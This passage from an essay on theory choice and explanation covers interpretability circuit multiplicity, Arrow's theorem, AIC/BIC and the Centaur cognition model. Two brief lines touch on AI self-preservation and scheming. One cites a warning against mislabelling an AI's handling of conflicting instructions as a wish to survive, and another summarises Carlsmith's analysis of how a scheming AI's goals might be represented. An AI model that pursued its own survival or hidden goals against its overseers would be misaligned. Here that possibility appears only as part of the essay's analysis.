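In the other, they began with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could carry out each algorithm's intermediate steps. Their causal test required that changing a step in the algorithm have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. They found 159 ways of mapping the algorithms onto the network that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

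When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. The circuit search never found exactly one interpretation for a network, and the algorithm search did so for fewer than 2% of networks. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the counts, up to about four functions. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it has one more unit than an entirely different one.

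Yet the researchers knew every connection in these networks, so they had a complete and indisputable causal account of each output. They still could not find a unique simplified account. A realist can insist that the complete account is the correct explanation, but this is like preferring the list of the robot's 40 turns, which is accurate because it omits nothing.

A realist can also object that the circuit test is too easy, because it shows that part of the network could do the job alone, not that this part does the job when the whole network is running. The objection is fair for the 85 circuits but less so for the 159 placements, which had passed a causal test. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it omits.

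### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) later tested whether such multiplicity matters in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, which usually suggests different mechanisms, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Two researchers who report different circuits may therefore agree about the computation without realising it.

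*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. So researchers need to test in each case whether two circuits amount to the same explanation.

A causal test can give different answers depending on the change one makes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 units in a language model that answers questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while replacing their values with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. Both results are true. The first compares the units' normal values with zero and the second compares them with values from another question, so they answer different contrastive questions of the kind van Fraassen described.

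Yavuz also tested two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, changing 12 selected units made the model prefer the intermediate answer (here, Simba). Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common were each enough to make the model prefer the intermediate answer. In those cases, there is no single answer to which units were responsible, although every claim about what a given subset can do is true or false.

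### Which disagreements come back

Some disputes end when people look more closely. For example, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two contradictory explanations of one network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that both missed much of the network's internal structure, and offers a more complete explanation that unifies them. As a check, the paper uses this explanation to prove minimum levels of performance, which worked for a large fraction of the networks studied. Many of the networks where the proof failed did not fit the explanation, so the check could also detect errors.

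*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a useful way to tell such cases apart. An explanation can vary because of chance in the data, which more data will reduce. It can fit badly because nobody has thought of a better one, which seems to be what happened here. Researchers can also measure one thing and make a claim about another, as when they call a general difficulty with conflicting instructions a wish to survive. None of these problems gives a realist a reason to doubt that there is one answer. But incompatible explanations can also fit equally well by the standards in use, as in the smallest networks that Méloux and colleagues studied. Someone then has to change the standards to choose between them, and the data don't determine which change to make.

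Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose standards for explanations of neural networks, and their framework is realist in its aims. To be valid at all, an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities in it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make testable predictions. They then compare valid explanations by "virtues", which they define as reliable signs of truth. Among the most important are simplicity, success with new data, and being *hard to vary*. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

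log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*.

This is close to the negative of the code length that defenders of a single score want to minimise. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi require only that *E* score better than similar explanations, and several very different explanations can meet that requirement at once. They also leave the measure of complexity open and say that defining simplicity properly is an unsolved problem. When virtues conflict, they recommend aiming for the best trade-off on a frontier. So people who agree that truth is the aim and examine the mechanism directly may still have to weigh accuracy against simplicity.

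They also have to choose a level of description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) surveys methods that describe single units, patterns spread over many units, and circuits, and notes that they are not mutually exclusive. Explanations at different levels can all be true, like those that cite opium's dormitive power and its chemistry. When they are all true, the realist doesn't need to rank them by truth, but an observer also can't use truth to choose between them.

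The choice of level matters most when the question is about a goal. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* contrasts two ways an AI system could be built. A "clean" system would store its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it, so an engineer could replace the goal without changing the rest. In a "messy" system, apparent goals would emerge from a tangle of habits and impulses triggered by different situations, with no clear line between aims, beliefs and abilities. Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in between. An engineer could find a clean system's goal by inspecting it, but could trace the cause of every action in a messy system and still have to decide whether "it is trying to reach the lamp" is a fair summary of what the parts do together.

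## Whether separate rankings can be combined into one

Kuhn thought there were many acceptable ways to weigh accuracy against simplicity and the other criteria. Okasha argues there may be none if we know only how the theories rank on each criterion.

Okasha treats each criterion as a voter and each theory as a candidate. One criterion might rank the theories from most to least accurate, for example, and another from simplest to most complicated. A rule then combines these rankings into an overall ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet four conditions at once, though each looks reasonable. Okasha thinks the conditions look just as reasonable for theories.

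### Majority voting among criteria

The obvious way to combine the rankings is by majority vote. In the robot's case, C ("always left") is simpler and has wider scope than both B ("towards the lamp") and the list A, so it beats each of them by two criteria to one. C would still win if it got 30 of the 40 turns wrong, because the accuracy ranking shows only that C comes last, not by how much.

Majority voting can also fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose an observer has three other explanations:

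| Explanation | Errors in 40 turns | Length in bits | Share of the building's junctions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 30 | 80% |
| Y | 4 | 10 | 60% |
| Z | 9 | 15 | 100% |

An observer might rank three explanations in the order X, Y, Z for accuracy; Y, Z, X for simplicity; and Z, X, Y for scope. X beats Y on accuracy and scope, Y beats Z on accuracy and simplicity, and Z beats X on simplicity and scope. Whichever explanation the observer puts first, another beats it on two of the three criteria. This cycle is called the Condorcet paradox.

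### Arrow's four conditions

Arrow asked whether any other rule does better. Applied to explanations, his conditions are:

1. *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria are.
2. *Weak Pareto*: an explanation that beats another on every criterion ranks above it overall.
3. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two explanations depends only on how they compare with each other on each criterion, not on how either compares with a third.
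4. *Non-dictatorship*: there is no criterion such that beating a rival on it always guarantees a higher place overall.

The overall ranking must also be complete and transitive. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all these requirements when there are three or more explanations to rank.

With only two criteria, we can see fairly quickly why the conditions clash. Suppose X is more accurate than Y, Y is simpler than X, and the rule puts X above Y. By independence, it must put X above Y in every case where X is more accurate and Y is simpler, wherever Z comes. One such case is:

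- accuracy: X, Y, Z
- simplicity: Y, Z, X

Here the rule puts X above Y, and it puts Y above Z because Y is better on both criteria. By transitivity, X must come above Z. But Z is simpler than X, so the overall order again follows accuracy, and by independence it must do so whenever X is more accurate than Z and Z is simpler. Similar arrangements extend this to every pair, which makes accuracy a dictator. If the rule put Y above X instead, simplicity would be the dictator. A tie between X and Y doesn't avoid this result, because X would still come above Z and the argument could start from that pair.

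The earlier score for the robot, which counts each error as two bits, doesn't have this problem. It ranks B above C because B is more accurate, and above A because B is simpler. Compared with B, C saves seven bits but makes six more errors, while A makes four fewer errors but takes 30 more bits. A rule that uses only rankings can't distinguish these two trades, but the score can because it includes the size of each gain and loss.

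### Ways out that keep the rankings

When there are only two rivals, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply and majority voting meets all four conditions. Most of Kuhn's examples had two rivals, such as oxygen and phlogiston. But Okasha points out that much of science involves more. Climate scientists compare many models, and someone who finds a correlation has at least three explanations to consider, because either variable may cause the other or something else may cause both. Similarly, an observer of the robot can always think of another rule.

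Another way out is to accept a dictator. A strict empiricist might rank theories by accuracy and use the other criteria only to break ties. This meets Arrow's other three conditions, but Okasha objects that someone must choose the order of the tie-breakers, for instance whether simplicity comes before scope. He also objects, more seriously, that data usually contain random errors, and a theory may fit best because it also fits those errors. Suppose the robot does steer by the lamp but errs at random at one junction in ten. On a second trip past the same 40 junctions, B should get about four turns wrong. The list A should get about seven wrong, because it repeats the errors of the first trip and misses the new ones. An observer who cares only about long-run accuracy therefore has a reason not to rank explanations by accuracy on past data alone.

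A rule could also pick only the best explanation instead of ranking them all. Okasha reports that versions of Arrow's theorem still apply if the choices have to meet some reasonable consistency requirements.

The remaining option is to restrict which rankings the rule has to handle. If every gain in simplicity reduced accuracy, for example, the two rankings would always be opposites. Okasha doubts that this trade-off always holds, and the robot's D, which is both longer and less accurate than B, shows that it doesn't. He adds that such a restriction might not avoid the theorem anyway.

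### Could the rankings have been different?

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, gives a better reason to restrict the domain. Voters could have had different preferences, but which of two theories is simpler could not have been different. New data can change which theory fits best but not which is simplest. The lengths of A, B, C and D in the observer's language stay the same however the robot turns, so a rule for ranking these four explanations never has to handle a case in which A is the simplest.

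Morreau uses a small model to show how much difference this makes. Each theory in the model is a set of possible worlds, and it is true if the actual world is one of them. Its fit depends on how close its nearest world is to the data. With three worlds, there are seven theories. If two criteria could each rank seven theories in any order, with ties allowed, there would be 2,236,627,849 pairs of rankings. In the model there are at most 511, because the simplicity ranking is fixed and there are only 511 possible sets of data. A later paper, *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Kuhn Vindicated* (Morreau 2015), argues that Kuhn's criteria can likewise rank Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems in only a few ways, so Okasha's argument doesn't apply to them.

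Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, calls this a "well-taken criticism" and admits that he had overlooked the point. He has some doubts about it, because the philosopher David Hull held that a theory keeps its identity through historical descent, and on that view a theory might have been a good deal simpler than it is. But his main reply is that Arrow's proof doesn't need every possible combination of rankings, and that impossibility results also hold for many smaller sets of combinations. When he wrote, he did not know whether they held when simplicity is fixed and accuracy can vary freely. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, Nguyen (2019) reports a proof that they don't, which supports Morreau.

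If the order of A, B and C for simplicity is fixed, with C the simplest, a rule can meet the conditions by putting C first and ranking A and B by accuracy. This always gives a complete and transitive ranking. Accuracy isn't a dictator, because C comes first even when B is more accurate, and simplicity isn't one either, because A can come above B even though B is simpler. But this is a bad rule, since C would come first even if it were wrong at every junction. Okasha reports John Weymark's proof that rules that meet the conditions have a similar fault whenever neither criterion has ties, because the order of at least one pair among any three theories depends on a single criterion.

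The rule can also change how it ranks two explanations when a third is removed. Suppose A is ahead of B because it is more accurate. If the observer drops C, B becomes the simplest explanation left and moves ahead of A, although nothing about A or B has changed. A canonical score would have to work for any set of explanations, not just these three. Fixing the simplicity of each explanation helps less here, because different sets of explanations can have very different patterns of accuracy and simplicity. Morreau accepts a version of this point. He proves a variant of Arrow's theorem that requires variety between theories instead of variety in how the same theories could rank, and he shows that his own model contains enough variety for the theorem to apply. He leaves open whether real science contains enough.

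### Living with an occasional cycle

Marcoci and Nguyen (2017), in *Scientific rationality by degrees*, object that Okasha's argument treats rationality as all or nothing. If rationality comes in degrees, a rule that rarely produces a cycle can be more rational than one that often does, even though both violate one of Arrow's requirements.

The same philosophers also use Kuhn's point that the criteria are imprecise. Scientists who end up with a cycle can reconsider whether they interpreted each criterion in the best way, since a slightly different interpretation may remove the cycle. The philosophers accept that how much reinterpretation is reasonable varies between fields and scientists.

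In the case of X, Y and Z, a small change is enough, but different changes produce different winners. The order for simplicity was Y, Z, X. If another measure of simplicity moved X above Z, X would win the vote against both rivals. If it moved Z above Y instead, Z would win both votes. Reinterpreting the criteria can therefore give the observer a ranking, but not a unique one, and the observer could easily choose the interpretation that gives the result they wanted.

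### Using more than rankings

Okasha thinks the most promising solution is to base the rule on more information. The idea comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who in 1970 replaced voters' rankings with numbers representing how much each voter would benefit from each outcome.

The numbers help only if they contain more information than a ranking does. If only their order matters, so that we could replace accuracy scores of 3, 2 and 1 with 100, 2 and 1, the scores are equivalent to a ranking and the theorem applies. Sen found that it still applies if the differences between scores on one criterion are meaningful but we can't compare them with differences on another. To avoid the theorem, the observer must be able to compare criteria in some way, such as by judging that B's advantage over C in accuracy is greater than C's advantage over B in simplicity.

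Comparing percentages is enough if every criterion has a natural zero and no negative values. The observer could then say that one theory has 10% less scope than another but is 15% more accurate. One rule that uses only such comparisons divides the number of correct turns by the length. It gives C 10 correct turns per bit, B 3.6, D about 2.9 and A 1, and the order stays the same if we measure length in bytes. This rule meets Arrow's conditions in Sen's form for numbers. But it also ties C with a one-bit theory that gets 30 of the 40 turns wrong, so a rule can meet the conditions without being sensible.

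Bayes' rule avoids the theorem in a similar way. Okasha treats the prior and the likelihood as two criteria. A hypothesis that is better on both gets a higher posterior, the order of two hypotheses depends only on their own priors and likelihoods, and neither criterion is a dictator. The domain is restricted, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the priors of competing hypotheses can't add up to more than 1. But Okasha proves that even on this domain, no rule that used only the order of the probabilities could meet these conditions, so the restriction doesn't explain how Bayes' rule avoids the theorem.

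In the robot example, B was more probable than C in the observer's original language, but C became more probable when "lamp" took ten more bits to describe. C had the higher prior and B the higher likelihood in both cases, so a rule that used only these two rankings would have to produce the same overall ranking both times.

Okasha's other example is the *Akaike criterion*, which statisticians use to choose between families of hypotheses. It scores each family by

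(log-likelihood of the best-fitting hypothesis) − (number of adjustable parameters),

and the highest score wins. Suppose we compare B with one error rate and B with separate error rates for the first and last 20 junctions, and all four errors came in the second half. The best log-likelihoods are about −13.0 and −10.0, using natural logarithms. After subtracting one parameter from the first and two from the second, we get −14.0 and −12.0, so the version with two rates wins. If we charged 4 for each parameter instead of 1, the scores would be −17.0 and −18.0, and the version with one rate would win. Both charges meet Arrow's conditions in Sen's form.

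This is why Okasha thinks escaping Arrow's problem generally leads back to Kuhn's. With enough information there are acceptable rules, but too many of them. Economists have found further conditions that single out particular rules for social choice, such as adding up everyone's welfare, but Okasha doubts that the corresponding conditions could be defended for theories. He leaves open whether the arguments for Bayes' rule or the Akaike criterion could show that either is uniquely correct.

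### When there are no numbers to compare

In *Theory Choice and Social Choice: Okasha versus Sen*, Stegenga (2015) agrees that we sometimes have comparable numbers and that ignoring them would be irrational. But he argues that in most cases of interest we have only rankings. For example, when biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had any parameters to count. Okasha himself had said that we can probably do no more than rank theories by fruitfulness.

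Stegenga adds that even numerical measures depend on conventions. Statisticians usually measure how badly a prediction fits by adding up the squares of its errors, but they could add up the fourth powers. The choice of measure can change which prediction fits better, as with the late and erratic predictions of an agent's path.

He also argues that Bayes' rule only moves the problem to the prior. If simplicity, scope and fruitfulness help determine the prior, scientists need a rule for turning them into probabilities, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule too. This objection is good when the criteria give only rankings, but weaker when the prior depends on a measured quantity, as when an observer halves the prior for each extra bit in an explanation's length.

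In his reply, Okasha sees little real disagreement, since he had claimed only that Sen's way out works in some cases. He also corrects Stegenga's claim that two criteria must share a scale before we can compare them, because comparing percentages doesn't require this. Other measures of fit exist, but Okasha thinks it an exaggeration to call the sum of squares entirely conventional, because it has many desirable properties.

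*Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* supports a more pessimistic view. It presents new proofs of Arrow's theorem for criteria measured on any combination of different scales, and concludes that we could avoid the theorem only by drawing implausibly fine distinctions between theories. Mixed scales matter in practice because an observer may have exact figures for errors but only a rough ranking for fruitfulness.

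### Grades instead of rankings

A scientist who can't measure a theory's fruitfulness may still be able to grade it as, say, very good or fair. Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015), in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, propose turning these grades into numbers with a scoring function. Their method always gives a complete and transitive ranking, and it satisfies Arrow's conditions once these are reformulated for numerical scores.

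The difficulty is deciding how many points each grade is worth. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, imagines the grades that an astronomer might have given around 1600:

| Theory | Accuracy | Consistency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Copernicus | Good | Bad | Very good |

If "good" is worth 5 points, "fair" 3 and "bad" 0, Ptolemy gets 13. Copernicus gets 5 plus whatever "very good" is worth, so he wins if it is worth 9 and loses if it is worth 7. We can't work out which number to use from the astronomer's judgement that the theory is very good.

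Boyer-Kassem therefore uses only the order of the grades, but he assumes that all the criteria share one scale, so that "good" for accuracy is the same grade as "good" for simplicity. He lists eight conditions similar to Arrow's and applies a result by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, which shows that infinitely many rules satisfy them. To narrow these down, he adds a condition that limits the effect of mistaken grades. Suppose Ptolemy's theory ranks at least as high as Copernicus's overall, although Copernicus's is better on simplicity. Changing the simplicity grades should then neither raise Copernicus's overall result nor lower Ptolemy's. No rule guarantees this for every pair of theories, but exactly one guarantees it for *polarised* pairs, in which the higher one theory's grade is on a criterion, the lower the other's is.

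This rule, called Majority Judgment, ranks theories by their median grade and breaks ties using the grades closest to the median. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories both have a median of "good", and Ptolemy's wins the tie because its other grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's theory wins. Scientists can therefore use the rule to combine grades and weights, but they still have to supply the weights. Boyer-Kassem presents his framework as a precise version of Kuhn's thesis rather than a refutation of it.

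Boyer-Kassem concedes that a complete ranking may be undesirable when the question is which theories to teach or fund, since it is possible to teach two theories. Combining the judgements of several scientists raises a further problem. One method takes the median of each scientist's grades for a theory across the criteria, and then the median of those results across scientists. Another takes the median across scientists for each criterion first, and then the median across criteria. Boyer-Kassem gives an example with three scientists and three criteria in which these two methods rank the theories in opposite orders.

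Under Majority Judgment, an explanation of behaviour can also get a high overall grade despite a serious fault. Suppose the observer gives accuracy, simplicity and scope equal weight, and grades C "excellent" for both simplicity and scope. C's median grade is then "excellent" however many turns it gets wrong. Using the median limits the effect of a single mistaken grade, but it limits the effect of a single deserved low grade too. The observer can prevent this by giving accuracy more than half the total weight, but then the median is always the accuracy grade, and the other criteria matter only in ties.

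### Errors and bits

Explanations of behaviour are often easier to measure than the theories Kuhn discussed. Once the observer has chosen a language and decided what counts as an error, they can count both errors and bits. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out an acceptable combined score for accuracy and simplicity. The earlier score, which counts each error as *w* bits, meets Sen's version of Arrow's conditions for every positive *w*. But the conditions don't favour any particular value of *w*, and whether A, B or C comes first depends on that value.

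The theorem is a bigger problem when the observer adds a criterion that has no natural unit, such as how well an explanation identifies the cause. The observer can avoid it by valuing that criterion in bits too. Suppose "two crossed light sensors steer the robot towards the lamp" takes 20 bits and predicts the same turns as B, which takes 10. An observer who would accept at most 5 extra bits to learn the mechanism ranks B higher, and one who would accept 15 ranks the sensor explanation higher. Both valuations are consistent with Arrow's conditions.

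## Whether the criteria really conflict

The robot's observer needed weights because none of the available explanations was best on every criterion. An explanation that nobody had thought of might have been, which would have made the weights unnecessary. But some conflicts between criteria follow from mathematics, so no new explanation can remove them. The case for pluralism is much stronger if the important conflicts are of this kind.

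### Finding the true model and predicting well

Statistics provides the clearest proof of a conflict. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) favours adding a parameter to a model only if this raises twice the log-likelihood by more than 2. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) requires a rise of more than ln *n*, where *n* is the number of observations. With 1,000 observations, ln *n* is about 6.9, so a parameter that raises twice the log-likelihood by 4 would be included under AIC but not under BIC.

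Suppose a robot passes 1,000 junctions and turns left at 532 of them. In one model, it tosses a fair coin at each junction. A second model has an adjustable rate of left turns, and setting that rate to 53.2% raises twice the log-likelihood by about 4.1. AIC therefore selects the adjustable rate, and BIC selects the fair coin.

BIC has the advantage of being *consistent*, which means that as data accumulate, it becomes certain to select the smallest model that contains the truth. AIC is not consistent. Even a useless parameter raises twice the log-likelihood by more than 2 roughly one time in six, however many observations there are. BIC makes this mistake less than 1% of the time with 1,000 observations and about 0.02% of the time with a million. But its higher threshold also makes it miss small effects that are real. We can calculate both kinds of mistake for 1,000 turns:

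| True rate of left turns | Criterion | How often it selects the wrong model | Typical error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | AIC | 15% | 1.2 percentage points |
| 50% | BIC | 0.9% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 53% | AIC | 32% | 2.0 percentage points |
| 53% | BIC | 77% | 2.8 percentage points |

(The typical error is the root mean square.) BIC does better if the robot is fair and worse if it is slightly biased.

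More data will reveal any particular bias. After 10,000 junctions, a 53% rate raises twice the log-likelihood by about 36 on average, far above BIC's threshold of 9.2. But BIC is then likely to miss some smaller bias, and the resulting error is larger, relative to the unavoidable error in estimating the rate, than it was with less data. Statisticians therefore look at a method's worst case, the true rate at which it does worst for a given *n*. The best achievable worst-case squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. According to *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* (van der Pas and Grünwald, 2014), AIC's worst-case error shrinks at this rate, while BIC's is larger by a factor of about log *n*. Standard Bayesian model comparison and traditional methods based on description length are also worse by this factor.

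Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no criterion can fully combine the two advantages. If a criterion is consistent, its worst-case error must exceed the best achievable by a factor that grows without limit as *n* increases. A later version of the theorem, which Yang (2008), in *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination*, states for two models, one of which contains the other, says how large the cost is. If the probability of wrongly choosing the larger model falls to zero as *q*ₙ, the worst-case error is at least of order

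(−log *q*ₙ) / *n*.

A criterion that makes this mistake with probability 1/*n* therefore does worse by a factor of log *n*. Averaging the models' predictions instead of choosing one model doesn't avoid the problem.

The conflict is real, but it can be very mild. A larger model often predicts badly at first because it has to learn its extra parameters from the data. Van der Pas and Grünwald study a *switch criterion* that allows for this by letting the larger model use the simple model's predictions for an initial period. The criterion averages over different lengths for this period and selects the larger model if the resulting predictions beat those of the simple model alone. It is consistent, and its worst-case error exceeds the best rate by a factor of only about log log *n*. For a million observations, log log *n* is about 2.6 using natural logarithms, though constants also affect the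 error.

One related conflict can be removed. BIC eventually predicts about as well as the best candidate model if the truth has finitely many parameters, and AIC does so if the truth is more complicated than any candidate. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) shows that a procedure that uses the data to tell which situation holds, and then applies the matching criterion, can do well in both. This result doesn't contradict Yang's theorem, because the result concerns what happens for each fixed truth as data accumulate, while the theorem concerns the worst case at each sample size.

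Statisticians often recommend BIC when the truth has finitely many parameters and AIC otherwise, but Yang (2006) disputes this rule. The biased robot is a counterexample, because its true model has a single parameter, yet AIC gives the better estimate after 1,000 turns. More data also does not always resolve the conflict between simplicity and prediction. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes pairs of regression models in which the larger one predicts new data better, although BIC becomes certain to select the smaller one as the amount of data grows. This can happen when the two models fit the observed data almost equally well, however much data there is.

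Yang's theorem is a problem for anyone who wants one method both to identify the true model and to keep the worst-case prediction error as low as possible. An observer can still use BIC to decide whether the robot is biased and AIC to forecast its turns, as people who think rankings depend on purpose would recommend. A Bayesian could also reject the worst-case standard. If they have a definite prior over the robot's possible rates, they can minimise the average error under that prior, and may not care about predicting badly at a rate they consider very improbable. This position is coherent, but it depends on the prior.

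### Two measures of explanatory power

Philosophers have also tried to measure explanatory power by stating conditions that any good measure should meet and proving that only one formula meets them. *The Logic of Explanatory Power* (Schupbach and Sprenger, 2011) does this for explanatory power in the narrower sense of how much less surprising a hypothesis *h* makes an event *e*.

According to one of their conditions, power increases with how strongly *h* raises the probability of *e*. Another says that adding an irrelevant claim to *h* makes no difference. A more technical condition concerns cases in which *e* is certain if *h* is false, and says that power must then not depend on how plausible *h* was beforehand. Schupbach and Sprenger admit that people's intuitions about this last condition may not be strong enough to settle the matter. With some formal requirements, the conditions lead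 to

power = [P(*h* | *e*) − P(*h* | not *e*)] / [P(*h* | *e*) + P(*h* | not *e*)].

The psychologists and philosophers Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori started from somewhat different conditions and derived another formula. When *h* makes *e* more probable, their measure is

power = [P(*e* | *h*) − P(*e*)] / [1 − P(*e*)],

which is the share of the remaining doubt about *e* that *h* removes. When *h* makes *e* less probable, they divide by P(*e*) instead. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

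If a hypothesis raises an event's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, Schupbach and Sprenger's measure of explanatory power and Crupi and Tentori's both give 0.80. If another hypothesis raises a different event's probability from 0.01 to 0.20, Schupbach and Sprenger's measure gives 0.92 and Crupi and Tentori's gives 0.19. The two measures therefore rank these explanations in opposite orders. The second hypothesis makes the event 20 times as probable, but the event is still unlikely.

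The measures also treat failures differently. Suppose *h* lowers the probability of *e* from 0.5 to 0.1, so that *h* scores −0.80 on both measures. If the result of an unrelated coin toss is added to what *h* is supposed to explain, the score rises to −0.73 on Schupbach and Sprenger's measure but stays at −0.80 on Crupi and Tentori's. Crupi and Tentori think that adding an irrelevant fact shouldn't make a bad explanation better. Each formula is unique given its own conditions, so the proofs don't show which conditions to accept.

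This matters less for ranking rival explanations of the same behaviour, although it looks like good evidence for pluralism. P(*e*) is then the same for every rival, and both measures increase with P(*e* | *h*), so both rank the rivals by likelihood. For instance, both rank B above C as an explanation of the robot's 40 turns. The measures can disagree about whether the lamp explains the robot's turns better than a flat battery explains why it stopped, but an observer doesn't have to choose between those two explanations.

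Both measures also give a perfect score to A, the list of turns, because A entails the whole record. They measure what the statistician I. J. Good called *weak* explanatory power, which ignores how improbable or complicated a hypothesis is. David Glass, in *How good is an explanation?*, argues that the overall goodness of an explanation should balance weak power against complexity, and defends a measure from a family that Good proposed:

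goodness = log [P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e*)] + *γ* log P(*h*),

where *γ* is between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 0, this is weak power alone. If *γ* is 1, it ranks hypotheses by their posterior probability.

With the code lengths we calculated earlier for the robot, A comes first if *γ* is below about 0.55, and B comes first if it is higher. So the ranking again depends on a free weight. Glass uses a further condition on complexity to choose one measure from the family, but an observer who rejects this condition can choose another. Unlike the disagreement about weak power, the disagreement about how much to penalise complexity can change which rival comes first.

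Explanatory power can also mean something besides making an event less surprising. *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power* discusses two widely accepted marks of a good explanation, tracing an event's causes far back and making the event predictable. These can conflict. Suppose a designer's decision made it more likely that a robot would have light sensors, and the decision affected the robot's turns only through the sensors. Knowing about the decision then can't predict a turn towards the lamp better than knowing about the sensors, and usually predicts it less well. But an explanation that mentions both traces the causes further back than one that mentions only the sensors, and predicts just as well. The observer no longer has to choose between depth and prediction, but has to decide whether the extra depth is worth a longer explanation.

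### How complete, how flexible, how portable

Economists have measured several merits of explanations on the same data about people's choices, so we can see whether the merits conflict in practice. Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, begin with the problem that a raw error rate doesn't show how much room there is for improvement. They define

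completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

The baseline is a simple rule of thumb. The lowest achievable error is estimated with machine learning or, when there is enough data, with a table of the best prediction for each situation.

If we use "always left" as the baseline for the robot, it makes 10 errors in 40 turns, while B makes 4. If B's errors are random, no rule can do better in the long run, and B is 100% complete. If another rule could reliably make only 2 errors, B would be 75% complete. The same accuracy can therefore mean either that the search for explanations is over or that the observer should keep looking.

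Completeness varies a lot between kinds of behaviour. In one experiment, people said how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of a lottery. Cumulative prospect theory, which allows people to distort probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains, was about 95% complete. In an earlier paper, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan found that when people tried to write down random sequences of coin tosses, existing theories captured only about 15% of the predictable variation. Most of the lottery model's remaining errors would remain in any model that uses the same information, so criticising it for them would be largely pointless. For the coin tosses, a better theory could be much more accurate, and no one has shown that it would have to be complicated.

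A model can also have high completeness because it is flexible. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang fit each model to a large amount of made-up behaviour as well as to real data. A model's *restrictiveness* is its average error on the made-up behaviour divided by the baseline's. A model that can fit anything scores 0, and one that fits made-up behaviour no better than the baseline scores 1.

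If we invent records by tossing a coin for each of the robot's 40 turns, a list like A can match every record, so its restrictiveness is 0. B gets half the turns wrong on average, as the baseline does, so it scores 1. A model that allows either "towards the lamp" or "away from it", whichever fits better, scores about 0.87. These figures don't depend on how many bits it takes to encode "lamp", but they do depend on which records we invent, so an observer has to decide what the robot might plausibly have done.

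Fudenberg, Gao and Liang found that some economic models with only a few parameters, including a common version of cumulative prospect theory, were very flexible, which a parameter count would not have shown. They recommend comparing models on a frontier of restrictiveness and fit to real data, but don't specify how much of one should be given up for more of the other.

A third measure is whether a model works in new settings. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg, Lei, Liang and Wu) compares economic models with black-box algorithms, which learn to predict without any stated theory, using 44 sets of data on how people value lotteries. The black boxes predicted better when trained and tested on the same set, but the economic models did better when tested on a different set.

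So "the most accurate explanation" was ambiguous even though everyone agreed on how to measure errors. An observer who expects more choices from the same people and similar lotteries should prefer the black box, and one who expects new people and new lotteries should prefer the economic model. The conflict would disappear if a future model predicted better in both cases, which could happen. Until then, the observer has to say where the predictions will be used.

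### The dispute over Centaur

In 2025, Binz and colleagues published *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, which describes Centaur, a model of human behaviour with far wider scope. Centaur is a language model that they trained further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, covering over 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants it had not trained on better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's story or structure, and on some tasks unlike those it had trained on.

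Bowers and colleagues deny in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that this explains human thinking. They found that Centaur could do things no person can, such as recalling 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. Limits on memory are among the main things psychologists want to explain, so a model without them is unlikely to produce human choices the way people do.

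The two sides partly want different things, since a model can predict people's choices without showing how they make them. But the memory result is also evidence about prediction, because Centaur behaves very unlike a person on that task. We can't tell from good scores on 160 experiments how a model will do on a task they didn't cover.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to find a short explanation. In one experiment, participants chose between two products using experts' ratings. Another language model generated a rule: people choose the product with the greater number of favourable ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule predicted choices less accurately than Centaur did. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In many of them, participants had followed the most reliable expert against the majority. The researchers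 changed the rule so that it combined both considerations, and the new version predicted about as well as Centaur.

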